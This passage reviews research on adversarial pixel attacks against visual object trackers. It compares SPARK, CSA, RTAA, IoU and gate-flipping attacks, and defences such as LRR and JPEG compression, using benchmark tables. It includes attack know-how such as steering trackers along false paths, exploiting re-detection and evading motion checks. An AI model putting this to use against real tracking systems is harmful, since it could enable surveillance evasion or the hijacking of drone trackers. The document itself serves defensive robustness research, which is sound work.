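Nakka and Salzmann attacked a long-term version of SiamRPN++ that widens its search region to 850 by 850 pixels when its confidence falls below 0.8. They used the long videos of VOT2018-LT and compared their drift attack with the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) of Yan and colleagues, which mainly suppresses the tracker's scores and shrinks its boxes.

| Attack | F-score, bound 8 | Speed, bound 8 | F-score, bound 16 | Speed, bound 16 |
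|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 16.3 | 0.61 | 16.3 |
| CSA on the template | 0.47 | 13.6 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| CSA on the template and search regions | 0.47 | 8.1 | 0.46 | 7.4 |
| Nakka and Salzmann, without the shift loss | 0.53 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| Nakka and Salzmann, with the shift loss | 0.18 | 12.4 | 0.08 | 16.3 |

The tracker's speed indicates which attacks often trigger the wider search, because a region of 850 by 850 pixels has about eleven times as many pixels as the normal one and takes longer to search. Attacking both the template and search regions with CSA roughly halved the speed. Some of that slowdown could come from the attack itself, because CSA computes a new perturbation for every search region and the speeds may include that time.

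The version of Nakka and Salzmann's attack without the shift loss avoids this problem because adding its stored perturbation takes almost no time. The speed still fell to 9.0 and 6.6, so the tracker must have been searching the wide region much more often than on clean video.

With the shift loss, the attack did far more damage and the tracker ran faster. The tracker compares only the highest score with its threshold, so if the false candidate that this loss promotes scores 0.9, the tracker keeps its search region narrow, as if it had found the object. When an attack only suppresses scores, the tracker has no good match, so it searches a wider area and sometimes finds the object again.

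At the higher bound, the attacked tracker ran at 16.3 frames per second, exactly the speed of the unattacked one. The unattacked tracker has to search the wide region whenever the object is away. *Siam R-CNN* (2019) gives an average of 12.4 disappearances per video in this dataset, each about 41 frames long, so the object is away in about 12% of all frames. A tracker that never widened its search should run faster than the unattacked one. The false candidate's score therefore probably still fell below the threshold in some frames. The frame-by-frame scores would be better evidence than the speeds, but Nakka and Salzmann don't report them.

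CSA can also defeat re-detection by altering the template. At a bound of 16, this cut the F-score to 0.28, even though the low speed suggests that the tracker often searched a wide area. A tracker with an altered template looks for the wrong thing, so searching more of the image may not help. Unexpectedly, CSA did less damage when it also altered the search regions, perhaps because the two perturbations interfered with each other.

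The long-term version of DaSiamRPN lost less accuracy than SiamRPN++. Its F-score fell from 0.48 to 0.35 (27%) at a bound of 8 and to 0.26 (46%) at a bound of 16, while SiamRPN++ lost 70% and 87%. DaSiamRPN's speeds don't explain the difference, because it ran at 20.3 to 20.5 frames per second both with and without the shift loss. Two of the CSA runs were faster than the unattacked tracker. DaSiamRPN's training on lookalikes may have helped. A mismatch between the tracker and the generator may also have helped, if Nakka and Salzmann used a generator they had trained on plain SiamRPN.

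### What this means for a false path

The false position has to score above both the object and a fixed threshold, as it does when a tracker uses a confidence threshold for template updates. In the earlier SPARK example, the false candidate scores 0.55, which is higher than the object's score, but a tracker with a threshold of 0.8 would still start a wide search.

Nakka and Salzmann tried to steer the long-term SiamRPN++. When the false path was the object's own path shifted by 150 pixels on each axis, the tracker followed it in about 25% of frames, even with the tolerance widened to 50 pixels. When the false path had a constant direction, the tracker followed it in 35.3% of frames. Both results are below those for plain SiamRPN++ on short videos, but the videos, offsets and tolerances also differ. Without speeds or scores for these runs, readers cannot tell how many of the missed frames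 came after a wide search.

Re-detection could also help an attacker. In an 850-pixel region, the peak of the response map could move roughly four times as far from the centre as in the normal region. An attacker might therefore briefly suppress every score, wait for the region to widen and then create a confident false target far away. Nakka and Salzmann did not test this.

### LTMU under the IoU attack

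LTMU combines re-detection with a meta-updater, a learned rule that guides when the tracker updates its model of the object. Jia and colleagues also ran their IoU attack on LTMU. The table shows how much LTMU, SiamRPN++ and DiMP each lost, as a share of the tracker's original score.

| Dataset and measure | SiamRPN++ | DiMP | LTMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT2018-LT, F-score | 27.5% | 27.3% | 14.8% |
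| VOT2018, EAO | 68.8% | 41.9% | 38.5% |
| OTB100, average overlap | 28.2% | 11.8% | 23.1% |
| NFS30, average overlap | 22.6% | 11.2% | 26.8% |

On the long videos of VOT2018-LT, the attack reduced LTMU's performance only about half as much as that of the other two trackers. It also needed an average of 54.2 queries per frame against LTMU, compared with 21.2 against SiamRPN++, which suggests that LTMU's boxes were harder to move.

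Re-detection may well explain the long-video result. Objects in VOT2018-LT often leave the picture, so a tracker that can look for them again has more chances to recover. LTMU's resistance to the attack on these videos was not general. On OTB100 and on NFS30, a set of 100 videos that average 479 frames, it lost about twice as much as DiMP, and on NFS30 it also lost more than SiamRPN++.

But the experiment can't separate the effect of re-detection from that of the meta-updater, because Jia and colleagues don't report results for LTMU with either component switched off. DiMP also updates its model, though without LTMU's learned rule, and it lost as much as SiamRPN++ on VOT2018-LT. This suggests that updating alone wasn't enough, but DiMP differs from LTMU in other ways too.

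The F-score is a further complication because it rewards a tracker for reporting no box when it has lost the object. Lukežič and colleagues define precision as the average overlap over the frames in which the tracker reports a box, and recall as the average overlap over the frames in which the object is visible. Suppose the object is always visible, and a tracker follows it with an overlap of 0.7 in half of the frames and has lost it in the rest. If the tracker reports a box in every frame, precision, recall and F-score are all 0.35. If it reports no box while it is lost, precision rises to 0.7 and the F-score to 0.47, although it follows the object in no more frames than before. LTMU's smaller loss could therefore come partly from more reliable confidence scores.

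The VOT2018 row is the least useful for judging re-detection. The benchmark restarts a tracker after it loses the object, so LTMU has no chance to find the object by itself. Searching elsewhere also counts against it. LTMU failed 150 times on the clean videos, compared with 51 for SiamRPN++, and Jia and colleagues attribute this to LTMU's re-detection module.

### How long recovery takes

No published experiment appears to have stopped a pixel attack on a single-object tracker partway through a video and timed the recovery. The closest substitute is a test by Karthik and colleagues on clean video with a section removed. They let each tracker follow its object for 100 frames, then skipped 300 frames, choosing the cut so that the object reappeared as far as possible from its last position. They counted a recovery if the tracker's box reached an overlap of 0.5 with the object within the next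 200 frames. Their average recovery time includes only successful recoveries.

| Tracker | Explicit re-detection | Recoveries in 50 videos | Recoveries within 30 frames | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | No | 7 | 2 | 39 frames |
| ATOM | No | 25 | 12 | 34 frames |
| MBMD | Yes | 27 | 15 | 28 frames |
| FuCoLoT | Yes | 33 | 10 | 55 frames |
| SPLT | Yes | 36 | 20 | 19 frames |

SPLT and MBMD both build on SiamRPN, and Karthik and colleagues attribute their improvement over it to the added re-detection and verification. SPLT recovered five times as often as SiamRPN, usually in less than a second, but it failed to recover in 14 of the 50 videos.

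ATOM's result shows that factors other than explicit re-detection matter. Karthik and colleagues attribute its 25 recoveries to a search region with 25 times the object's area. SiamRPN's region has about 16 times the area of a square object, so ATOM's is only a quarter wider. The extra width alone seems unlikely to have more than tripled the recoveries, and ATOM's different way of recognising the object may have contributed.

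After a video cut, as when a successful attack ends, the tracker has a clean frame and a box in the wrong place. A cut is harder to recover from in one way, because the object may look different after ten missing seconds. But an attack can distort the size of the box and corrupt what the tracker has learned, which a cut doesn't do.

An attacker can also choose where the false path ends. If it ends on empty road, the tracker's confidence score should drop when the perturbation disappears, and a re-detecting tracker will widen its search. If it ends on a car that looks like the original one, the score may stay high in the clean frames too, in which case the tracker would not widen its search.

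*Banshee* provides some evidence for this second case, although its attack shakes the camera instead of altering pixels. In simulation, about a second of shaking often made SiamRPN switch to another person or vehicle nearby. A switch counted only if the tracker was still on the wrong object when the simulation ended. With the two camera mounts tested, SiamRPN switched in 83% and 90% of trials, and DaSiamRPN in 93% and 97%. The trackers' confidence was about the same before and after the attack, so a confidence threshold would not have detected the switch.

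Studies of attacks on trackers that follow several objects report actual recovery times, but for a different task. In an example from *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, an attack on frame 10 caused all objects to be dropped by the tracker MeMOTR, which started new tracks only at frame 25. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) explains a similar delay in trackers that link separate detections. After the attack, such a tracker keeps the hijacked track for a set number of frames and accepts the real object as a new track only after detecting it a set number of times. A single-object tracker that starts a new track must also establish that it is following the object the user marked.

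### Checks that don't rely on the tracker's own confidence

*Parallel Tracking and Verifying* (2018) describes PTAV, in which a separate Siamese network scores the tracker's box at intervals. If the score is too low, this verifier searches around the box for a better match. If it finds none, it starts checking every frame and enlarges the search area. When Lukežič and colleagues tested PTAV, it almost never found an object that had moved to the far corner of a large image, because it searched only near the last position.

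A verifier helps against an attack only if the perturbation doesn't fool it too. SPARK's perturbations lost nearly all their steering effect when Guo and colleagues applied them to another network, so a verifier with a different network might well reject the false position. Nakka and Salzmann's object-like patches steered several trackers and would be more likely to fool such a verifier. Even without an attack, SPLT followed the wrong object in 21% of frames in the 16 videos with lookalike distractors, despite its verifier, compared with 15% for SiamRPN.

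Motion limits check the path of the box instead of its appearance. For example, a Kalman filter predicts the next position from recent movement, and a program can reject a box that lands too far from the prediction. This would catch a sudden jump, but a false path that advances a few pixels per frame looks like ordinary motion. *FlyTrap* argues that more advanced checks of consistency over space and time can detect earlier attacks on trackers, including those that accounted for a Kalman filter, and its own attack was designed to get past such checks.

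A strict motion limit also slows recovery, since a tracker that has drifted far from its object has to jump back to it. In the test with the object in the far corner, four trackers searched the whole image evenly and, when they found the object, did so immediately. FCLT, which widens its search gradually, took an average of 77 frames, or about 2.6 seconds at 30 frames per second, but was the only tracker that succeeded every time. Lukežič and colleagues note that the gradual widening also protects FCLT from jumping to similar objects far away. An attacker could plant a distant false target if the tracker widens its search at once, or rely on the delay if it widens gradually.

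The tracker in *Siam R-CNN* searches the whole image in every frame, so it doesn't need a drop in confidence to trigger a full search. An attack can't drag its search region away from the object, and the object is available for matching as soon as a clean frame arrives. During the attack, the false target has to compete with the real object whenever the object is visible. But the false target can appear anywhere in the image, so its path no longer has to start near the object or move in small steps.

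## Independent tests of SPARK on later trackers and defences

Nearly all the SPARK results so far come from Guo and colleagues. Other groups have since tested the attack on newer trackers and against defences, and its effects ranged from almost nothing to near-total drift. All these tests measured only drift, even the one that used SPARK's targeted version.

### SPARK with another tracker's gradients

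Jia and colleagues compared SPARK with their IoU attack on the ResNet version of SiamRPN++. They used SPARK as a transfer attack, computing its perturbations without the target tracker's gradients. SPARK lowered precision on OTB100 by 2.7 points and average overlap by 6.6 points. Most of the tracker's boxes apparently stayed near the object's centre but fitted its outline less well.

The drop in precision is about a twelfth of what they measured in 2024 with this tracker's own gradients. Random noise in the IoU attack's tests lowered precision by more and overlap by about as much (6.4 points), so the transferred SPARK perturbations did no more harm than noise, although they may have been fainter. Jia and colleagues don't report the perturbations' size, the number of iterations or the tracker that supplied the gradients. Most of Guo and colleagues' own transfer tests also found small effects.

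### Transformer trackers

Many newer trackers compare the template and search region with a transformer, a network in which each part of an image can use information from every other part. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) tested four attacks on transformer trackers and older ones. The study ran RTAA and the untargeted version of SPARK using the attacked tracker's own gradients.

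SPARK and RTAA need a list of candidate boxes with scores and box corrections. SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN and TransT, an early transformer tracker, produce such a list. MixFormer, ROMTrack, DiMP and PrDiMP don't, so Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues didn't run either attack on them. These four trackers may still be vulnerable to a gradient attack, because an attacker with access to the network could write a new objective, such as the distance between the predicted box and a false position. MixFormer would be a particularly useful test because it also has a confidence-gated template.

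The next table gives the results where both attacks could run. TransT-SEG is a version of TransT that also outlines the object with a mask.

| Tracker and videos | Measure | No attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG, VOT2022 | EAO, boxes | 0.299 | 0.012 | 0.058 |
| TransT-SEG, VOT2022 | EAO, masks | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| TransT-SEG, VOT2022 | Share of video tracked before failure, boxes | 77.2% | 5.1% | 15.7% |
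| TransT, GOT-10k | Average overlap | 0.723 | 0.137 | 0.048 |
| SiamRPN, GOT-10k | Average overlap | 0.406 | 0.279 | 0.032 |
| DaSiamRPN, GOT-10k | Average overlap | 0.389 | 0.255 | 0.037 |

SPARK did more damage than RTAA on VOT2022 and less on GOT-10k, possibly because the two benchmarks score trackers differently. VOT2022 measures how long the tracker follows the object before it fails, so an attack that causes an early failure lowers the score even if the tracker would soon have recovered. On GOT-10k, the tracker runs to the end of the video, and later recoveries raise its score. SPARK may cause failures sooner while RTAA keeps the tracker off the object for longer, but the study doesn't report recoveries.

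The SiamRPN result is harder to explain. SPARK reduced SiamRPN's overlap by only 31%, compared with 81% for TransT. In the original test by Guo and colleagues, it reduced the AlexNet tracker's precision on OTB100 by 92%. RTAA reduced SiamRPN's overlap almost to zero, so SiamRPN isn't robust in general. The videos, measure and exact tracker differ from those in the original test, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the implementation or its settings differ too.

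The IoU attack needs only the boxes a tracker reports, so it could run on all seven trackers tested on GOT-10k. It reduced overlap by 26% for TransT, 18% for ROMTrack, 10% for MixFormer and 9% for both DiMP and PrDiMP. In some cases it had not finished a single video after 48 hours, but finished in under two hours when restarted from different random noise.

### A perturbation bound with no visible effect

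Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also tested SPARK and RTAA against TransT on UAV123 at five maximum perturbation bounds, from 2.55 to 40.8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Both attacks took ten iterations per frame, with steps of 0.3 for SPARK and 1 for RTAA. RTAA was about equally strong at the three largest bounds and weaker at the two smallest. It was more effective than SPARK at every bound except the smallest.

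SPARK's curves for the five bounds overlapped. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggest that SPARK is less sensitive to the bound because it adds up many earlier perturbations. One sentence in their paper implies that the bound mattered more for SPARK than for RTAA, but the plot's caption and the discussion contradict it.

Their pseudocode suggests a simpler reason. It clips the increment for the current frame but adds the sum of up to 30 earlier increments without clipping the total. Even at the smallest bound, 30 increments of 2.55 could change a pixel value by 76.5. The pseudocode also starts each increment from the previous one, rather than from zero as SPARK does, so changes in one direction could build up faster.

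The image measurements fit this reading. The study used SSIM, a similarity score that is 100% for identical images. In one video, one frame kept an SSIM of 99.95% at every bound, but seven others fell below 50% at a bound of 2.55, averaging about 37%. SSIM would normally have stayed around 90% or higher if no pixel value had changed by more than 2.55. At a bound of 40.8, 14 frames fell below 50%.

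SPARK's perturbation was therefore almost invisible in some frames and obvious in others, a difference that an average such as MAP can hide. Guo and colleagues' own runs may not have had this problem, because they used 68 steps in a full round, while ten iterations on every frame add up to 300 steps.

### Cleaning the frame before the tracker uses it

*LRR* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested SPARK against a defence that reconstructs the search region before the tracker processes it. The results aren't fully independent, because four researchers, including Guo, co-wrote both SPARK and *LRR*.

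The defence, LRR, has two parts. The first predicts each pixel's colour from its neighbours in the current frame and the frames just before it. The second slightly shifts the points at which the first samples the image. It bases the shifts on a text label for the object. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, selects this label using the template. Chen and colleagues trained both parts on images they had altered with FGSM.

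These tests used SPARK's released code in its default targeted mode, with gradients from the attacked tracker and the original iteration schedule. But the reported results show only how well the trackers followed the real object. The table gives precision, except for VOT2019, where it gives EAO.

| Backbone of SiamRPN++ and videos | No attack | SPARK | SPARK with LRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OTB100 | 91.4% | 69.8% | 89.3% |
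| ResNet-50, UAV123 | 79.5% | 40.8% | 79.3% |
| ResNet-50, LaSOT | 48.8% | 19.6% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-50, TrackingNet | 69.4% | 29.6% | 55.1% |
| ResNet-50, VOT2019 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.269 |
| MobileNetV2, OTB100 | 85.5% | 32.2% | 85.4% |
| MobileNetV2, UAV123 | 80.3% | 22.5% | 79.0% |
| MobileNetV2, LaSOT | 44.8% | 10.2% | 43.9% |
| MobileNetV2, TrackingNet | 63.6% | 17.1% | 54.1% |
| MobileNetV2, VOT2019 | 0.267 | 0.037 | 0.239 |

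Under SPARK, ResNet-50 lost 24% of its precision on OTB100 but between 49% and 60% on UAV123, LaSOT and TrackingNet, so its resistance on OTB100 is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance on other videos.

LRR restored most of the lost performance on every dataset, though a clear gap remained on TrackingNet. Chen and colleagues claim that on VOT2019 the ResNet-50 tracker with LRR does better under SPARK than the undefended tracker does on clean video. The EAO of 0.283 in their introduction would support this, but the 0.269 in their results does not. LRR also reduces accuracy somewhat when there is no attack, lowering the ResNet-50 tracker's precision on OTB100 from 91.4% to 87.8%.

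The defence takes 39 ms per frame and the ResNet-50 tracker another 16, so together they would process about 18 frames per second. SPARK took 76 ms per frame on the same tracker, about half of Guo and colleagues' time, probably because of faster hardware. That is still more than twice the 33 ms available per frame in live video.

Much simpler defences also worked well against SPARK. The next table gives the precision of the ResNet-50 tracker on OTB100.

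| Defence | No attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 69.8% | 32.7% |
| JPEG compression, quality 90% | 90.1% | 85.9% | 66.1% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 86.5% | 83.9% | 49.3% |
| Shrinking to 70% and enlarging again | 85.9% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| LRR | 87.8% | 89.3% | 86.9% |

JPEG compression recovered three quarters of the precision lost to SPARK and lowered precision on clean video by only 1.3 points. It was much less effective against the RTAA attack. SPARK's perturbation seems to depend on fine detail that ordinary image processing destroys. Many cameras compress their video, so an attacker might have to add the perturbation after compression.

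Training the tracker on perturbed images didn't help. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of perturbation, and ResNet-50's precision on OTB100 under SPARK was between 61.0% and 69.6%, compared with 69.8% without a defence. The defence that Jia and colleagues designed alongside RTAA lowered precision to 60.6%.

Chen and colleagues don't report a test in which the attacker knows about LRR and computes gradients through both it and the tracker. Such an attacker could look for perturbations that survive the reconstruction. JPEG compression and resizing need the same test. The results therefore show only how well the defences work against a version of SPARK that isn't adapted to them.

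### The effect of frame rate

Chen and colleagues also used NFS, a set of 100 high-speed videos available at both 30 and 240 frames per second. SPARK relies on similarity between successive frames, so the higher rate should help it. The table shows what share of its original precision the ResNet-50 tracker lost under each attack.

| Attack | Loss at 30 frames per second | Loss at 240 frames per second |
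|---|---|---|
| SPARK | 32% | 77% |
| RTAA | 63% | 47% |
| IoU attack | 30% | 8% |
| CSA | 67% | 53% |

Only SPARK became more effective at the higher frame rate. With MobileNetV2, its effect rose from 66% to 90%, while RTAA's fell from 71% to 63%. Smaller movements between frames make tracking easier, which could weaken the other attacks, but SPARK apparently benefits more from the similar frames than it loses from the easier tracking.

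Another explanation is the false path, which moves a certain number of pixels per frame. The faster version has about eight times as many frames, so the path can end much further from the object. This leaves fewer frames that count as correct only because the path happens to be close to the object. Running an untargeted attack on both versions would separate these effects.

### Drone trackers that skip part of their network

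Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, studied transformer trackers that save computation by skipping some of their layers. This is a different team from the one behind the 2020 generator attack on SiamFC. They didn't run SPARK, but they used RTAA as a frame-by-frame baseline on one of these trackers, AVTrack, with a bound of about 8, compared with about 6.4 for their own attack, API.

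| Videos | Precision without attack | RTAA | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTB70 | 84.3% | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| UAV123 | 84.8% | 27.3% | 11.6% |
| UAVDT | 82.1% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| VisDrone | 86.0% | 33.0% | 16.4% |
| UAV123 at 10 frames per second | 83.2% | 34.2% | 16.1% |
| UAVTrack112 | 80.3% | 21.2% | 16.8% |

RTAA removed 59% to 77% of the precision, so adaptive transformer trackers are also vulnerable to an attack designed for older trackers. It ran at only 4.6 frames per second, compared with 62.5 for API. Liang and colleagues retrained Nakka and Salzmann's universal attack on AVTrack, which lowered precision to 54.0% on DTB70 and 67.2% on UAV123. They report no results for the directional version of that attack.

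API targets the gates that determine which layers run. Each gate computes a score and runs its layer only if the score exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in the image can switch a whole layer on or off. A generator is trained with gradients through the tracker to produce perturbations that flip the gates. About 5% of the early gates flipped on average, but 90% of the deepest ones did, because each flip changes the features that later layers receive.

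Liang and colleagues separated the effect of the gates from that of the rest of the perturbation. On DTB70, average overlap was 65.0% on clean video and 8.2% under attack. Overlap was 50.4% when they kept the perturbed images but restored the original gate decisions, and 37.0% when they used clean images with the attacked gate decisions. The gates therefore account for much, but not all, of the damage.

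Another test is less convincing. Removing the gate term from the generator's training left the tracker's precision at 52.7%, but reducing the term's weight left it at 84.8%, slightly higher than with no attack. Reducing the weight should give a result between those of the full attack and the version without the gate term, so one of these runs may have failed.

API also trains its generator to flatten the tracker's response map. That suits drift, but it provides no strong peak at a chosen position.

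None of these studies repeats the path-following test on a transformer tracker. TransT would be an obvious first choice because it provides the candidate list that SPARK's targeted objective needs.

### Why the SPARK results differ

Four tests ran SPARK against the ResNet version of SiamRPN++ on OTB100. Precision fell by 29.8 points in Guo and colleagues' drift test, 33.3 in Jia and colleagues' 2024 test, 21.6 in Chen and colleagues' test and 2.7 in the 2021 transfer test. The most likely reason for the small drop in the transfer test is the source of the gradients. The drop in Chen and colleagues' test may be smaller than in Guo's and Jia's because they used the targeted version of the attack, whose false path starts near the object.

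A tracker's backbone also affects how much precision it loses, but the size of this effect depends on the videos. In Chen and colleagues' tests on OTB100, the tracker with a MobileNetV2 backbone lost 62% of its precision and the one with ResNet-50 lost 24%. On LaSOT, the losses were 77% and 60%.

The stated bounds don't help much in comparing the studies. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues give SPARK's original limit as 10, while Chen and colleagues give 0.3, which matches SPARK's step size and is probably not a limit on the whole perturbation. The studies also use different iteration counts, and TransT's large losses may be partly due to SPARK running ten iterations per frame in the bound tests.

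Both studies that ran SPARK with the attacked tracker's gradients added the perturbation directly to the search region, so it never went through the tracker's resizing. Resizing could weaken the attack considerably, since in Chen and colleagues' tests, shrinking the search region by a tenth and enlarging it again undid about two thirds of SPARK's damage on OTB100.
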